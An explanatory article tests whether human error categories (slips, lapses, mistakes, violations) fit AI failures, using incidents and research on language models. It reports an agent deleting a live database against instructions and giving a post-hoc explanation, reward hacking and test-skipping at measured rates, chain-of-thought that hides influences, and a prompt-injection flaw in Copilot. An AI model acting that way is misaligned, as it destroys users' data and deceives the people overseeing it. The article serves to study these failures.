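# Human error taxonomies applied to classifying AI failures

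## How human errors are classified, and what it takes for a classification to fit AI

An error taxonomy is a set of categories, with rules for applying them, that sorts failures by type or cause. Psychologists and safety researchers developed the classic taxonomies to explain why capable people make errors when operating equipment such as trains, reactors and hospital drug pumps. One of the most widely used divides human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, and treats violations, which are deliberate, as separate. Engineers, journalists and people who maintain incident databases now apply the same terms to failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, along with newer ones such as "hallucination", the common label for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Whether the older terms fit AI is an open question, because their inventors had in mind an actor with intentions, limited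 memory and wandering attention.

### One deletion, several names

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental-management platform. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume through Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The deletion took effect at once and the API offered no way to undo it, although Railway's own dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway later recovered the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, put the outage at 30 hours.

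Crane, whose post on X made the incident public, asked the agent to explain itself. In the reply quoted in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment (the copy that developers use for testing) and had not checked. In another part, printed by Gizmodo, it described the deletion as its own attempt to "fix" a credential mismatch. Its instructions had told it never to guess and never to run destructive commands in git, the tool that stores versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so deciding which rule it broke takes some interpretation.

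If the deletion was a slip, the agent meant to delete a test volume but deleted the live one, and the remedy is a confirmation step or an undo. If it was a mistake, the plan itself was bad, since nobody should delete storage to fix a login problem, and the agent needs better information or better training. If it was a hallucination, the fault was a false statement about what the command would do, which suggests checking such statements against the documentation before anything acts on them. If it was a violation, written rules were too weak, and Railway or PocketOS should have enforced them through permissions.

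According to the OECD entry's summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, the agent "mistakenly" deleted the database after "misinterpreting" a task. Abdelwahab wrote of an interpretation that drifts and, a few sentences later, of a next-word predictor doing what next-word predictors do. Railway's repairs were a 48-hour undo for deletions made through the programming interface and a review of how it presents the different kinds of token. Both would help whichever of the four labels applies, but they limit the damage from the next such command and do not address whatever led the agent to issue it.

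Labels for the same failure vary just as much in other cases. In July 2025 Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, reportedly failed to create a folder and then moved a product manager's files as if the folder existed, which overwrote all but one of them. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page attributes the loss to "misinterpreting" a command sequence. An article stored in the same database describes Gemini as hallucinating, and the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) refers to "hallucinated shell commands".

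### What the human categories sort

An error has four basic elements: the intention, the action, the outcome and the context. The psychologist James Reason set these out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, and added that which element to start from depends on the purpose of the classification. A hospital that grades events by the harm to patients starts from the outcome. Someone who lists the conditions under which people lose their place in a task, such as interruptions, starts from the context. Classifying errors by the visible action is easy but doesn't show their causes. A person may omit a step because they never planned it, forgot it, left it out while acting, or missed the gap when they checked their work.

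Reason himself first favoured intention. His scheme runs through a short series of questions. Did the person intend to act at all? If so, did the actions go as planned? If they did, did they achieve the desired outcome? The answers, with violations added, yield four types:

- A slip is an action that departs from what the actor intended, although the plan was adequate. Someone means to switch on the toaster and switches on the kettle.
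- A lapse is a failure of memory in carrying out an adequate plan. Someone comes home to find on the hall table the letter he meant to post.
- A mistake is an action that goes as planned, where the plan was wrong for the goal. A traveller relies on last year's timetable and arrives, exactly as planned, an hour after the last train.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule the actor knows. A driver in a hurry exceeds the speed limit.

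This scheme draws on two lines of research. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman published a classification of action slips in 1981 and, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008), separated slips from lapses in 1984. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen approached error by studying expertise. In a 1974 study, he and a colleague watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time the electricians used practised skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When skill was not enough, they applied learned rules, such as first checking whether the device was plugged in, and when no rule applied, they reasoned from general knowledge of electronics. Rasmussen gave these skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels their general form in 1983. Reason's *Human Error* (1990) combined the two lines. It treated slips and lapses as failures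 of skilled routine and divided mistakes into rule-based ones, where the person misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one, and knowledge-based ones, which occur in situations new to the person.

The categories imply a theory of what causes errors. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* traces slips to limited attention and strong habit. In about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips, a familiar routine replaces the intended one. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. Telling such a driver to be more careful would do little, but a warning at the bridge might have helped. Reason argues that people cannot easily change human cognition but can change the conditions in which it fails.

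He also warned against judging how serious an error was by the damage it caused. The same kind of slip that boils a kettle at home can help cause a disaster in a nuclear control room. Even for people, the categories can overlap, since failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. *OntoPret* (2025), a framework for interpreting human behaviour, still relies on the distinction between them because a machine that works with people should respond differently to an unintended slip than to a deliberate shortcut.

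All four definitions refer to something inside the actor: an intention, a memory, a plan or knowledge of a rule. For the PocketOS deletion, the command, the damage and the surrounding conditions are on record, but the agent's intention is not. The agent generated a paragraph after the event, which stands in for that missing record.

### Language models, agents and traces

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to follow instructions. It outputs text and needs other software to do anything else. The model and this software together make an AI agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has set.

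The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps into an input. The model responds with text. If that text has the form of a command, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the next input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In the PocketOS case, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the scaffolding was Cursor, a code editor.

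Many models also produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and this text can be revealing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests. They caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produces the output, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to conceal the behaviour.

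A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results. Investigators outside the company concerned rarely have one, because public databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, which would resemble a misperception, or it may have identified them and complied anyway, which would be something closer to a violation. The public information is not enough to determine which occurred.

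### Three tests of fit

A human category fits AI failures to the extent that it passes three tests:

- Agreement: can independent coders apply the category to the available evidence and get the same result?
- Shared cause: do the cases in the category come about in the same way?
- Working remedy: does the category point to a measure that reduces failures of that kind?

A category can pass one of these tests and fail another. Coders may agree perfectly that an agent deleted a file and learn nothing about why it did, while Railway's undo works whatever the cause. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the observed failures of language models, the labels researchers give them, the underlying failure modes that nobody can measure directly, and the engineering interventions, each of which typically covers several labels. Agreement between coders shows that they apply the labels consistently,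 but it takes experiments to argue that failures with the same label share a cause.

Some categories of human error point to a remedy. Panko reports a 1984 study by C. M. Allwood, who observed students solving mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. The students spontaneously caught 83 per cent of their execution errors, such as faulty calculations, but none of the steps they had skipped. As a result, skipped steps made up 9 per cent of the errors they committed but 29 per cent of the errors left at the end, which gives people checking such work a reason to look for missing steps.

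The agreement test needs a number, and raw agreement is a poor one, because two coders who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, supplies figures for a worked example. He wanted to know how often language models, when they get a mathematical word problem wrong, have noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it, which looks a good deal like a lapse. A language model acting as inspector, and human reviewers who were native speakers of the eleven languages involved, judged the same 142 wrong answers:

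| | Reviewer: dropped a detail | Reviewer: did not |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: dropped a detail | 38 | 56 |
| Inspector: did not | 14 | 34 |

The inspector and the reviewers agree on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 0.507 of the total. The inspector applied the label to 94 answers (0.662) and the reviewers to 52 (0.366). If each had labelled at random at those rates, both would have said yes in 0.662 × 0.366 = 0.242 of cases and no in 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.214, so chance agreement is 0.457, allowing for rounding. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. The same inspector and reviewers reached 0.932 on whether the final answer was correct.

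Most of the inspector model's disagreement with people on this category came from its original prompt. A second set of native speakers reviewed the same answers, and on the 121 where they gave a definite verdict, their kappa with the first set was 0.659. Beesetty then gave the inspector model the instructions that the people had used, and its kappa with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that could be compared. Both groups of people saw the same illustrative example, so part of their agreement may come from the example rather than the definition. A low kappa may result from poor instructions rather than a poor category, and it takes a second human coder to find out.

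High kappa values also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 from two coders who screened 50 incident records. That is good agreement about whether an incident belonged in the study and, if not, on what ground to exclude it, but it is harder to agree on why an incident happened.

### The spreadsheet problem

Human errors are also hard to classify when only the result survives. Nearly all research on spreadsheet errors examines finished files, which show a wrong number but not the thinking behind it. Panko (2008) argues in *Thinking is Bad* that the scheme of slips, lapses and mistakes suits the observation of people at work, and that researchers must validate it before applying it to completed spreadsheets. Rasmussen's levels are even harder to apply to finished files, because an investigator normally has to hear a person think aloud to know whether they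 are following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge.

A disagreement between two raters shows how hard it can be to infer the cause of an error from the result. Panko and his colleague Richard Halverson sorted 209 errors from a spreadsheet experiment into mechanical errors (typing, pointing and similar slips), logic errors and omissions. They disagreed over a single error, made by three participants, who had added expenses to revenues to calculate income instead of subtracting them. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one. The wrong sign may have come from a typing slip or a false belief about income, and the cell looks the same either way. They settled on mechanical after a discussion, but had no new evidence. Their otherwise close agreement is encouraging, though they had also devised the categories, and other raters might have agreed less often.

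Panko says a taxonomy has failed if different people cannot apply it reliably. By that standard, the slip–mistake distinction can succeed for the errors of an electrician who talks as he works and fail for the errors in a spreadsheet found on a server, even though the psychology is the same in both cases.

The trace of an AI agent falls between those two. It preserves the order of the steps and the text produced along the way, which a spreadsheet does not, but its written reasoning may not reliably show what caused the action. An investigator with the full trace of the PocketOS deletion could at least check whether the assumption about the staging environment appears before the command or only in the explanation that followed, which is impossible with the explanation alone.

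## Slips, lapses and mistakes: does an AI system have a plan it can fail to carry out?

Suppose the trace of the PocketOS deletion did contain the assumption about the staging environment, written before the command. An investigator would still have to decide whether that text was the agent's plan. One argument holds that nobody could ever decide this, because a language model has no plans of its own. It has three premises:

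1. A slip is a failure relative to the actor's own intention.
2. To classify an act as a slip, an investigator must be able to identify that intention apart from the act.
3. A language model has no intention that anyone can identify in this way.

If all three are true, nobody can sort the failures of language models into slips and mistakes.

The reference to the actor's own intention comes from Reason's definition. Someone who switches on the kettle has slipped only if they meant to do something else, such as make toast. Independent evidence of the intention is needed because an investigator could otherwise call any bad outcome a slip by supposing that the actor meant something better. With people, the evidence is usually their own account, such as the Welsh bus driver's testimony at the inquest. Such accounts can be wrong or self-serving, but people can normally say what they were trying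 to do.

In a language model, four things might serve as a plan: the user's instruction, the training objective, the written reasoning, and some representation inside the network.

### Four candidates for the plan

The user's instruction is the easiest record of intention to find, because it is written before the agent acts, and coders can usually agree on what it asked for. But the intention is the user's, not the agent's. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the example of a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip. If a nurse then gives the patient 5 milligrams, the patient does not get what the physician intended, but the nurse has done what she meant to do. An agent fails the user's instruction whether it misreads the request, plans badly, types the wrong command or refuses, so the instruction alone cannot separate slips from mistakes.

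The training objective at least belongs to the system. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that we should understand a language model by looking at the problem it developed to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. It compares language models to Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. Natural selection explains why nutcrackers have good memories, but not what a particular nutcracker was looking for on a particular morning. An investigator of a slip needs to know what the system was aiming at on one occasion, and the training objective does not show this because it is the same for every output. Judging outputs by the objective also gives odd results, since a fluent falsehood may be exactly the kind of likely text that training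 favours and so would not count as a failure. And since developers train most models further, to follow instructions or solve problems, there are several objectives to choose from.

Written reasoning looks more promising. It comes before the act, concerns the task at hand, and resembles the talk of the technicians Rasmussen studied as they looked for faults in electronic instruments. But it may not reflect what drives the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote explanations that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biasing cues of this kind lowered accuracy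 by as much as 36 per cent.

Those two models are now out of date, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to models that had been trained to do so. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

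Both experiments show that written reasoning can leave out an influence on the answer. This is damaging if the aim is to find everything that caused the answer, but an investigator looking for a slip only needs the text to state what the action was for and to affect the action. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the behaviour that the hint called for too hard for a model to manage without intermediate steps, and the models then wrote those steps down. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a plan in a long task than in a quick answer.

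This gives a usable rule for some agent failures. If an agent writes that it will delete the test volume and then issues a command with the live volume's identifier, the action departs from the stated plan, and two coders could agree on that without settling whether machines have intentions. If the agent wrote only that it would delete "the volume", the trace does not contain enough information to tell whether the action departed from the plan. An explanation like the one Crane obtained cannot supply that information, because it cannot have guided the command.

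The most direct evidence of a plan comes from inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The finished line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

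In this case, something exists before the act, researchers can identify it separately from the act, and changing it changes the act. Language models can therefore have something like a plan. Still, this plan covers one line of verse, and two candidate endings were active at once, which makes it hard to say that the model intended either. The same team reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also did not find a slip, since the model carried out whatever plan they left in place. In a slip, "rabbit" would dominate at the start of the line, but the line would end with an unrelated word even though nobody had interfered.

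### Knowing the answer and getting it wrong

The experiments closest to the distinction between slips and mistakes test a model's knowledge rather than its intentions. When a model gets a question wrong despite being able to answer it, the error looks like a failure of execution. If it never had the answer, the error looks more like Reason's knowledge-based mistake, as when a junior doctor gives a normal dose because he does not know that kidney disease requires a lower one.

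Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built a procedure for telling the two apart. They tested three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model first answered each question six times, once by taking the most probable word at every step and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as lacking the knowledge if the correct answer never appeared, and as having it if the correct answer appeared all six times. They set aside the cases in between.

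They then asked the questions with known answers again in four altered settings. The mildest, called Truthful, added a request for factual and precise answers. Persona put the request in the voice of a character. Alice-Bob used a story, with a few typing errors, about a weaker student answering test questions. Snowballing put three other questions with false answers before the real one. They classified any answer that was now wrong as an error despite knowledge.

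Under the Truthful setting, Llama changed its answer to the question about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral moved the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. To see whether the two kinds of error need different treatment, the researchers began the prompt with an extra instruction to give factual answers regardless of any issues in the text. The ranges below cover the three models and both question sets.

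| Setting | Known answers that came out wrong | Of these, corrected by the extra instruction | Unknown answers corrected by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–11.9% | 16.6–34.2% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 4.1–12.6% | 21.4–35.2% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–13.9% | 16.6–28.0% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–23.5% | 9.0–51.0% | 1.2–2.8% |

The gap between the last two columns is large and appears in every setting, but part of it follows from the definitions. A question counts as known because the model answers it under another wording, so any new wording has a fair chance of restoring the answer. The extra instruction is also nearly the same as the Truthful prompt, whose basic form was "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", so almost the same sentence produced errors in one step and removed them in the next. This suggests that these models are sensitive to wording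 in general and that the instruction has no special effect on their accuracy.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later avoided this problem by using activation steering, which changes the activity inside the network directly. Steering can bring out a correct answer only if the network holds it in some form. It cut errors made despite knowledge by up to 22 per cent and errors made from ignorance by less than 8 per cent. Because steering does not work through the prompt's wording, this result is better evidence that the two groups differ in cause and not just in how the researchers sorted them.

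The earlier study also tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 60 to 70 per cent of the time in the Snowballing setting and about 50 per cent in the others, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to diagnose a single answer. The errors also differed between models. Among questions that two models could both answer, the overlap between their errors despite knowledge was only 0.10 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, so one model's errors are a poor guide to which questions another will get wrong.

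Errors despite knowledge may deserve the name "slip", because they closely resemble some human slips. Reason describes a children's game in which one person asks a string of questions with the answers oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people say "yolk", even though they know that the yolk is the yellow part. The preceding answers pull them towards the wrong word, much as the false answers in the Snowballing setting pull a model towards another false one.

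The comparison is weaker when it comes to intent. The player of the game wants to give the right answer. In the Alice-Bob setting, the prompt describes Bob as the less able of two students, who needs only half marks to pass. A model that gives a wrong answer for Bob may have been writing a plausible continuation of the story, in which case it is not obvious that it failed to carry anything out. The false examples in the Snowballing setting could also act as a pattern to follow. Errors in the Truthful setting are harder to explain this way, because the only instruction in the prompt is to tell the truth. These errors were less common, but they are better candidates for a machine counterpart of the slip.

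Many of the errors that models make despite knowing the right answer show no sign of uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. The paper set the threshold for certainty at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge still counted as certain.

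These confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. The researchers compared the errors under the Alice-Bob prompt with those under a second prompt, which asked for help in the voice of a child with a school project. For Mistral on TriviaQA, using the first measure of certainty, the two sets overlapped by 28 per cent, against 5 per cent for randomly chosen errors. Further training to follow instructions made the problem worse. About a fifth of the plain Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

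A common safeguard is to have a model decline to answer when its certainty is low, but this does not catch these errors. Human slips are hard to catch for a similar reason, since a driver who thinks his double-decker is a single-decker feels no doubt that could warn him. However, certainty in these experiments is a property of probabilities, and the experiments do not show that the model has a feeling of confidence it could consult.

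Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked more closely at the gap between what a network encodes and what it outputs. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether an answer was correct. The signal was strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". For one version of Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at that position scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last word-piece of the response, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

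The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This made little difference on questions that the model nearly always got right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some of the others. These included questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one only occasionally, and questions where it gave a right and a wrong answer at similar rates. So the network can contain information that favours the right answer while the model repeatedly gives the wrong one.

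This is closer to Reason's definition than a test of knowledge is, because the discrepancy is between something inside the system and what the system does. It still falls short, because the researchers trained the probe on answers they had already marked as right or wrong, and a probe can find information that the network never uses when it writes. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a tendency towards likely text may override whatever favours the truth. A probe trained on one task also seldom did better on another than a simple score based on output probabilities, unless the two tasks required similar skills. If the models had a general aim of being correct that sometimes failed in execution, a probe trained on trivia should have worked better on other tasks.

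All of these methods except resampling require access to the model's internals, or at least to its probabilities, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) avoids this requirement by judging behaviour against the information available. Some questions ask for a value that the supplied document does not contain. A model that gives a value anyway has answered inappropriately, while a model that is wrong but expresses suitable doubt has made a different and less serious error. The measure does not require a theory of the model's intentions, but it also cannot distinguish slips from mistakes.

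### Shift ciphers and the pull of the familiar

Reason thought one principle governs the form of nearly all human errors. When a mental process lacks something it needs because of inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. In *Human Error*, he described two memory mechanisms behind this. Similarity matching retrieves stored knowledge that resembles the present situation. If several items match about equally well, frequency gambling selects the one the person has used most often. The bus driver's route matched both kinds of bus, and he normally drove the single-decker there. Psychologists also call such strong-habit errors capture errors.

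One might expect a language model trained on word frequencies to gamble in the same way, and McCoy and colleagues tested whether one did. Their clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode a message with a shift of two, one moves every letter back two places, so "Ygnn" becomes "Well". The procedure is the same for any shift and any message, so a person who can decode one sentence can decode another, however strange it is.

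McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in the shift-13 cipher, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the hidden text was a sentence from a news site, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable jumble of words. In one case of intermediate difficulty, GPT-4 wrote "Prophetic Users" where the hidden sentence had "Copyright Users".

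Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior expectation, shows why this might happen. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how common the answer is in text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but the correct one, so the second makes no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imperfect decoder gives the correct but unusual sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but familiar one a fit of 0.1, and that the familiar sentence is 20 times as common. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.9 for the correct sentence and 2 for the wrong one, so the wrong one has a probability of about 69 per cent. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict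 text should behave as if it were doing something like this calculation, not that a model performs it internally.

The frequency of the task itself had an even larger effect. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers was 0.82 for a shift of one, 0.02 for a shift of two and 0.76 for a shift of three. A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, but shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in a large sample of internet text. Sorting showed the same effect. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order with an accuracy of 0.80 and into reverse order with an accuracy of 0.32, and text on the internet mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. Reversing the order was not itself the problem, because GPT-4 sorted numbers with an accuracy of 0.82 in ascending order and 0.80 in descending order, which are mentioned about equally often.

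These results are from 2023 and don't show how well current models decode ciphers. A follow-up by the same group, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable hidden texts to 92 per cent for the most probable. The effect of task rarity had largely disappeared, though it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1-preview scored 99.9 per cent at forming words from the second letters of other words, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3 per cent. But it used far more text for second letters than for first letters, so the rarer task was still harder.

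That model is now two years old as well, and more recent work with ciphers is narrower. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and 26 possible shifts to choose from. Random letters favour no shift, so a steady preference can come only from the model. This isolates the gamble from the evidence, but it does not measure decoding accuracy, so it cannot show whether the gap between 47 and 92 per cent has closed. The gap may matter less in practice than it did, because an agent with a code editor can decode a shift cipher by running a short program that works equally well on common and uncommon sentences.

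GPT-4's errors follow the pattern that Reason describes, but it is less clear that they have the same cause. In a capture error, as Reason uses the term, a person carries out an intact piece of another routine. Someone asked to decode a shift of two who fell back on the familiar shift of 13 would turn "Ygnn" into "Ltaa" and continue in the same way. Given a coded version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it", GPT-4 instead replied "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", which no shift would produce. It had drifted towards English in general rather than towards a competing procedure.

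Some of its other errors do look like capture, the kind of error a driver makes by turning towards the office on a Saturday out of habit. In Pig Latin, the speaker moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay". McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a version that adds "-yay" to words beginning with a vowel, and gave it the rule and an example. GPT-4 still turned "in", "of" and "art" into "inay", "ofay" and "artay", which follow a more common version.

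The errors occur under different conditions, though. People make capture errors on tasks they have mastered, in familiar surroundings, while their attention is elsewhere. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. GPT-4 failed most on tasks it had rarely encountered, and a score of 0.02 is no evidence that it could decode a shift of two but was distracted. Both people and models tend to fall back on what is common when something is missing, but these experiments do not show that limited attention plays the role in models that Reason gives it in people. The remedies therefore differ. The bus driver needed a reminder at the bridge, whereas GPT-4 had already been given the shift and an example, and needed a procedure that did not depend on word frequencies.

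### Instructions lost in long inputs

Lapses are failures of memory, and a language model holds information in two places. The facts it learned in training are in its weights, which normally stay fixed during use. The information it needs to remember about the current task is in the input that the scaffolding assembles. Reason divides human memory failures into failures of input, where the material is never taken in, failures of storage and failures of retrieval. Applied to an agent, this division gives two quite different kinds of lapse.

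In the first kind, the instruction is missing from the model's input. Every model has a limit on the length of its input, and when a long task approaches that limit, the scaffolding cuts or summarises the older parts. If this removes the user's request to ask before deleting anything, the agent will carry on without it. The failure resembles Reason's forgotten letter on the hall table, except that the model has not forgotten anything, because its next input did not include the instruction. Unlike in the human case, an investigator with the trace can check exactly when the instruction vanished. The fault lies in the scaffolding, and the developer can fix it by exempting such instructions from the cuts.

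In the second kind, the instruction is still in the input but has too little effect. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of this in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 answered about 76 per cent of questions correctly when the document came first, 63 per cent when it came last and 54 per cent when it was in the middle, which was no better than the 56 per cent it scored with no documents. Models have since become much better at finding single facts in long inputs, but a fact that answers a question is easier to use than an instruction that must govern everything the agent does from then on.

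Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of instructions more directly in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent compared with a single complete request. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original request, so the splitting itself did not cause the loss. Repeating the earlier pieces in later turns recovered only part of the lost performance.

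That last result is evidence against simple forgetting, because a reminder should prevent a lapse. The researchers observed that models often attempted a full solution before they had all the requirements and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. This is closer to a mistake in Reason's sense, in which the model sticks to a bad plan, than to a lapse, in which it omits a step from a good one. The output alone can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the finished work is missing a requirement.

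An investigator can separate some of these cases by experiment, which is rarely possible with people. She can restore the agent's input to the point just before the failure, move the neglected instruction to the end, and rerun the step many times. If the agent now follows the instruction, the instruction's position or the input's length probably caused the failure, and "lapse" is a reasonable label with an obvious remedy. If the agent restates the instruction correctly but still acts against it, memory is not the problem.

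## Violations: can an AI system knowingly break a rule?

An agent that restates an instruction correctly and then acts against it seems to have broken a rule on purpose. People do this often. Reason's definition of a violation has three conditions:

- A rule applies to what the actor is doing.
- The actor knows the rule.
- The actor departs from it deliberately.

A driver who exceeds the speed limit because a tree hides the sign does not meet the second condition, and one whose accelerator sticks does not meet the third. Both drivers have broken the law without committing a violation in this sense.

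A deliberate departure need not be malicious. Most drivers who speed want to arrive on time and expect no harm to come of it. Someone who breaks a rule in order to cause damage commits sabotage, which Reason treated separately. Safety researchers also divide violations by the circumstances that produce them:

- A routine violation is a habit. Warehouse staff cut across the forklift lane every day because it is quicker and nobody objects.
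- A situational violation happens when the job makes the rule hard or impossible to follow. A roofer works without a harness because the roof has no anchor point.
- An exceptional violation is a rare response to unusual circumstances. A worker enters a gas-filled tank without breathing apparatus to rescue a colleague.

Whether a failure is an error or a violation affects the remedy. Organisations usually answer errors with redesign, such as a warning at the bus driver's bridge, and violations with sanctions, supervision or changed incentives. The kind of violation matters too, since threatening to dismiss the roofer won't help if there is nowhere to attach the harness. Nobody can dismiss or fine an AI agent, but its developers can change which behaviour training rewards, the nearest equivalent to changing its incentives.

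### Rules and reward hacking

An AI system is reward hacking when it scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task behind the measure. Reward hacking is a good test of the violation category because the system often has an instruction, an opportunity to break it and something to gain.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on its general suite of tasks and over 30 per cent of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. When METR asked the models about this behaviour, their answers showed awareness that users did not intend it.

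That awareness is relevant to the second condition, but the first is less certain because designers do not always state their intentions as rules. METR therefore tried adding explicit instructions to the prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results. With the original prompt, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent. Adding "Please do not cheat" left it at 80, "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70, and a request to use only methods that the designer probably intended raised it to 95. These differences may be noise, since all the figures are multiples of five, which would fit about 20 runs per prompt, but no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour.

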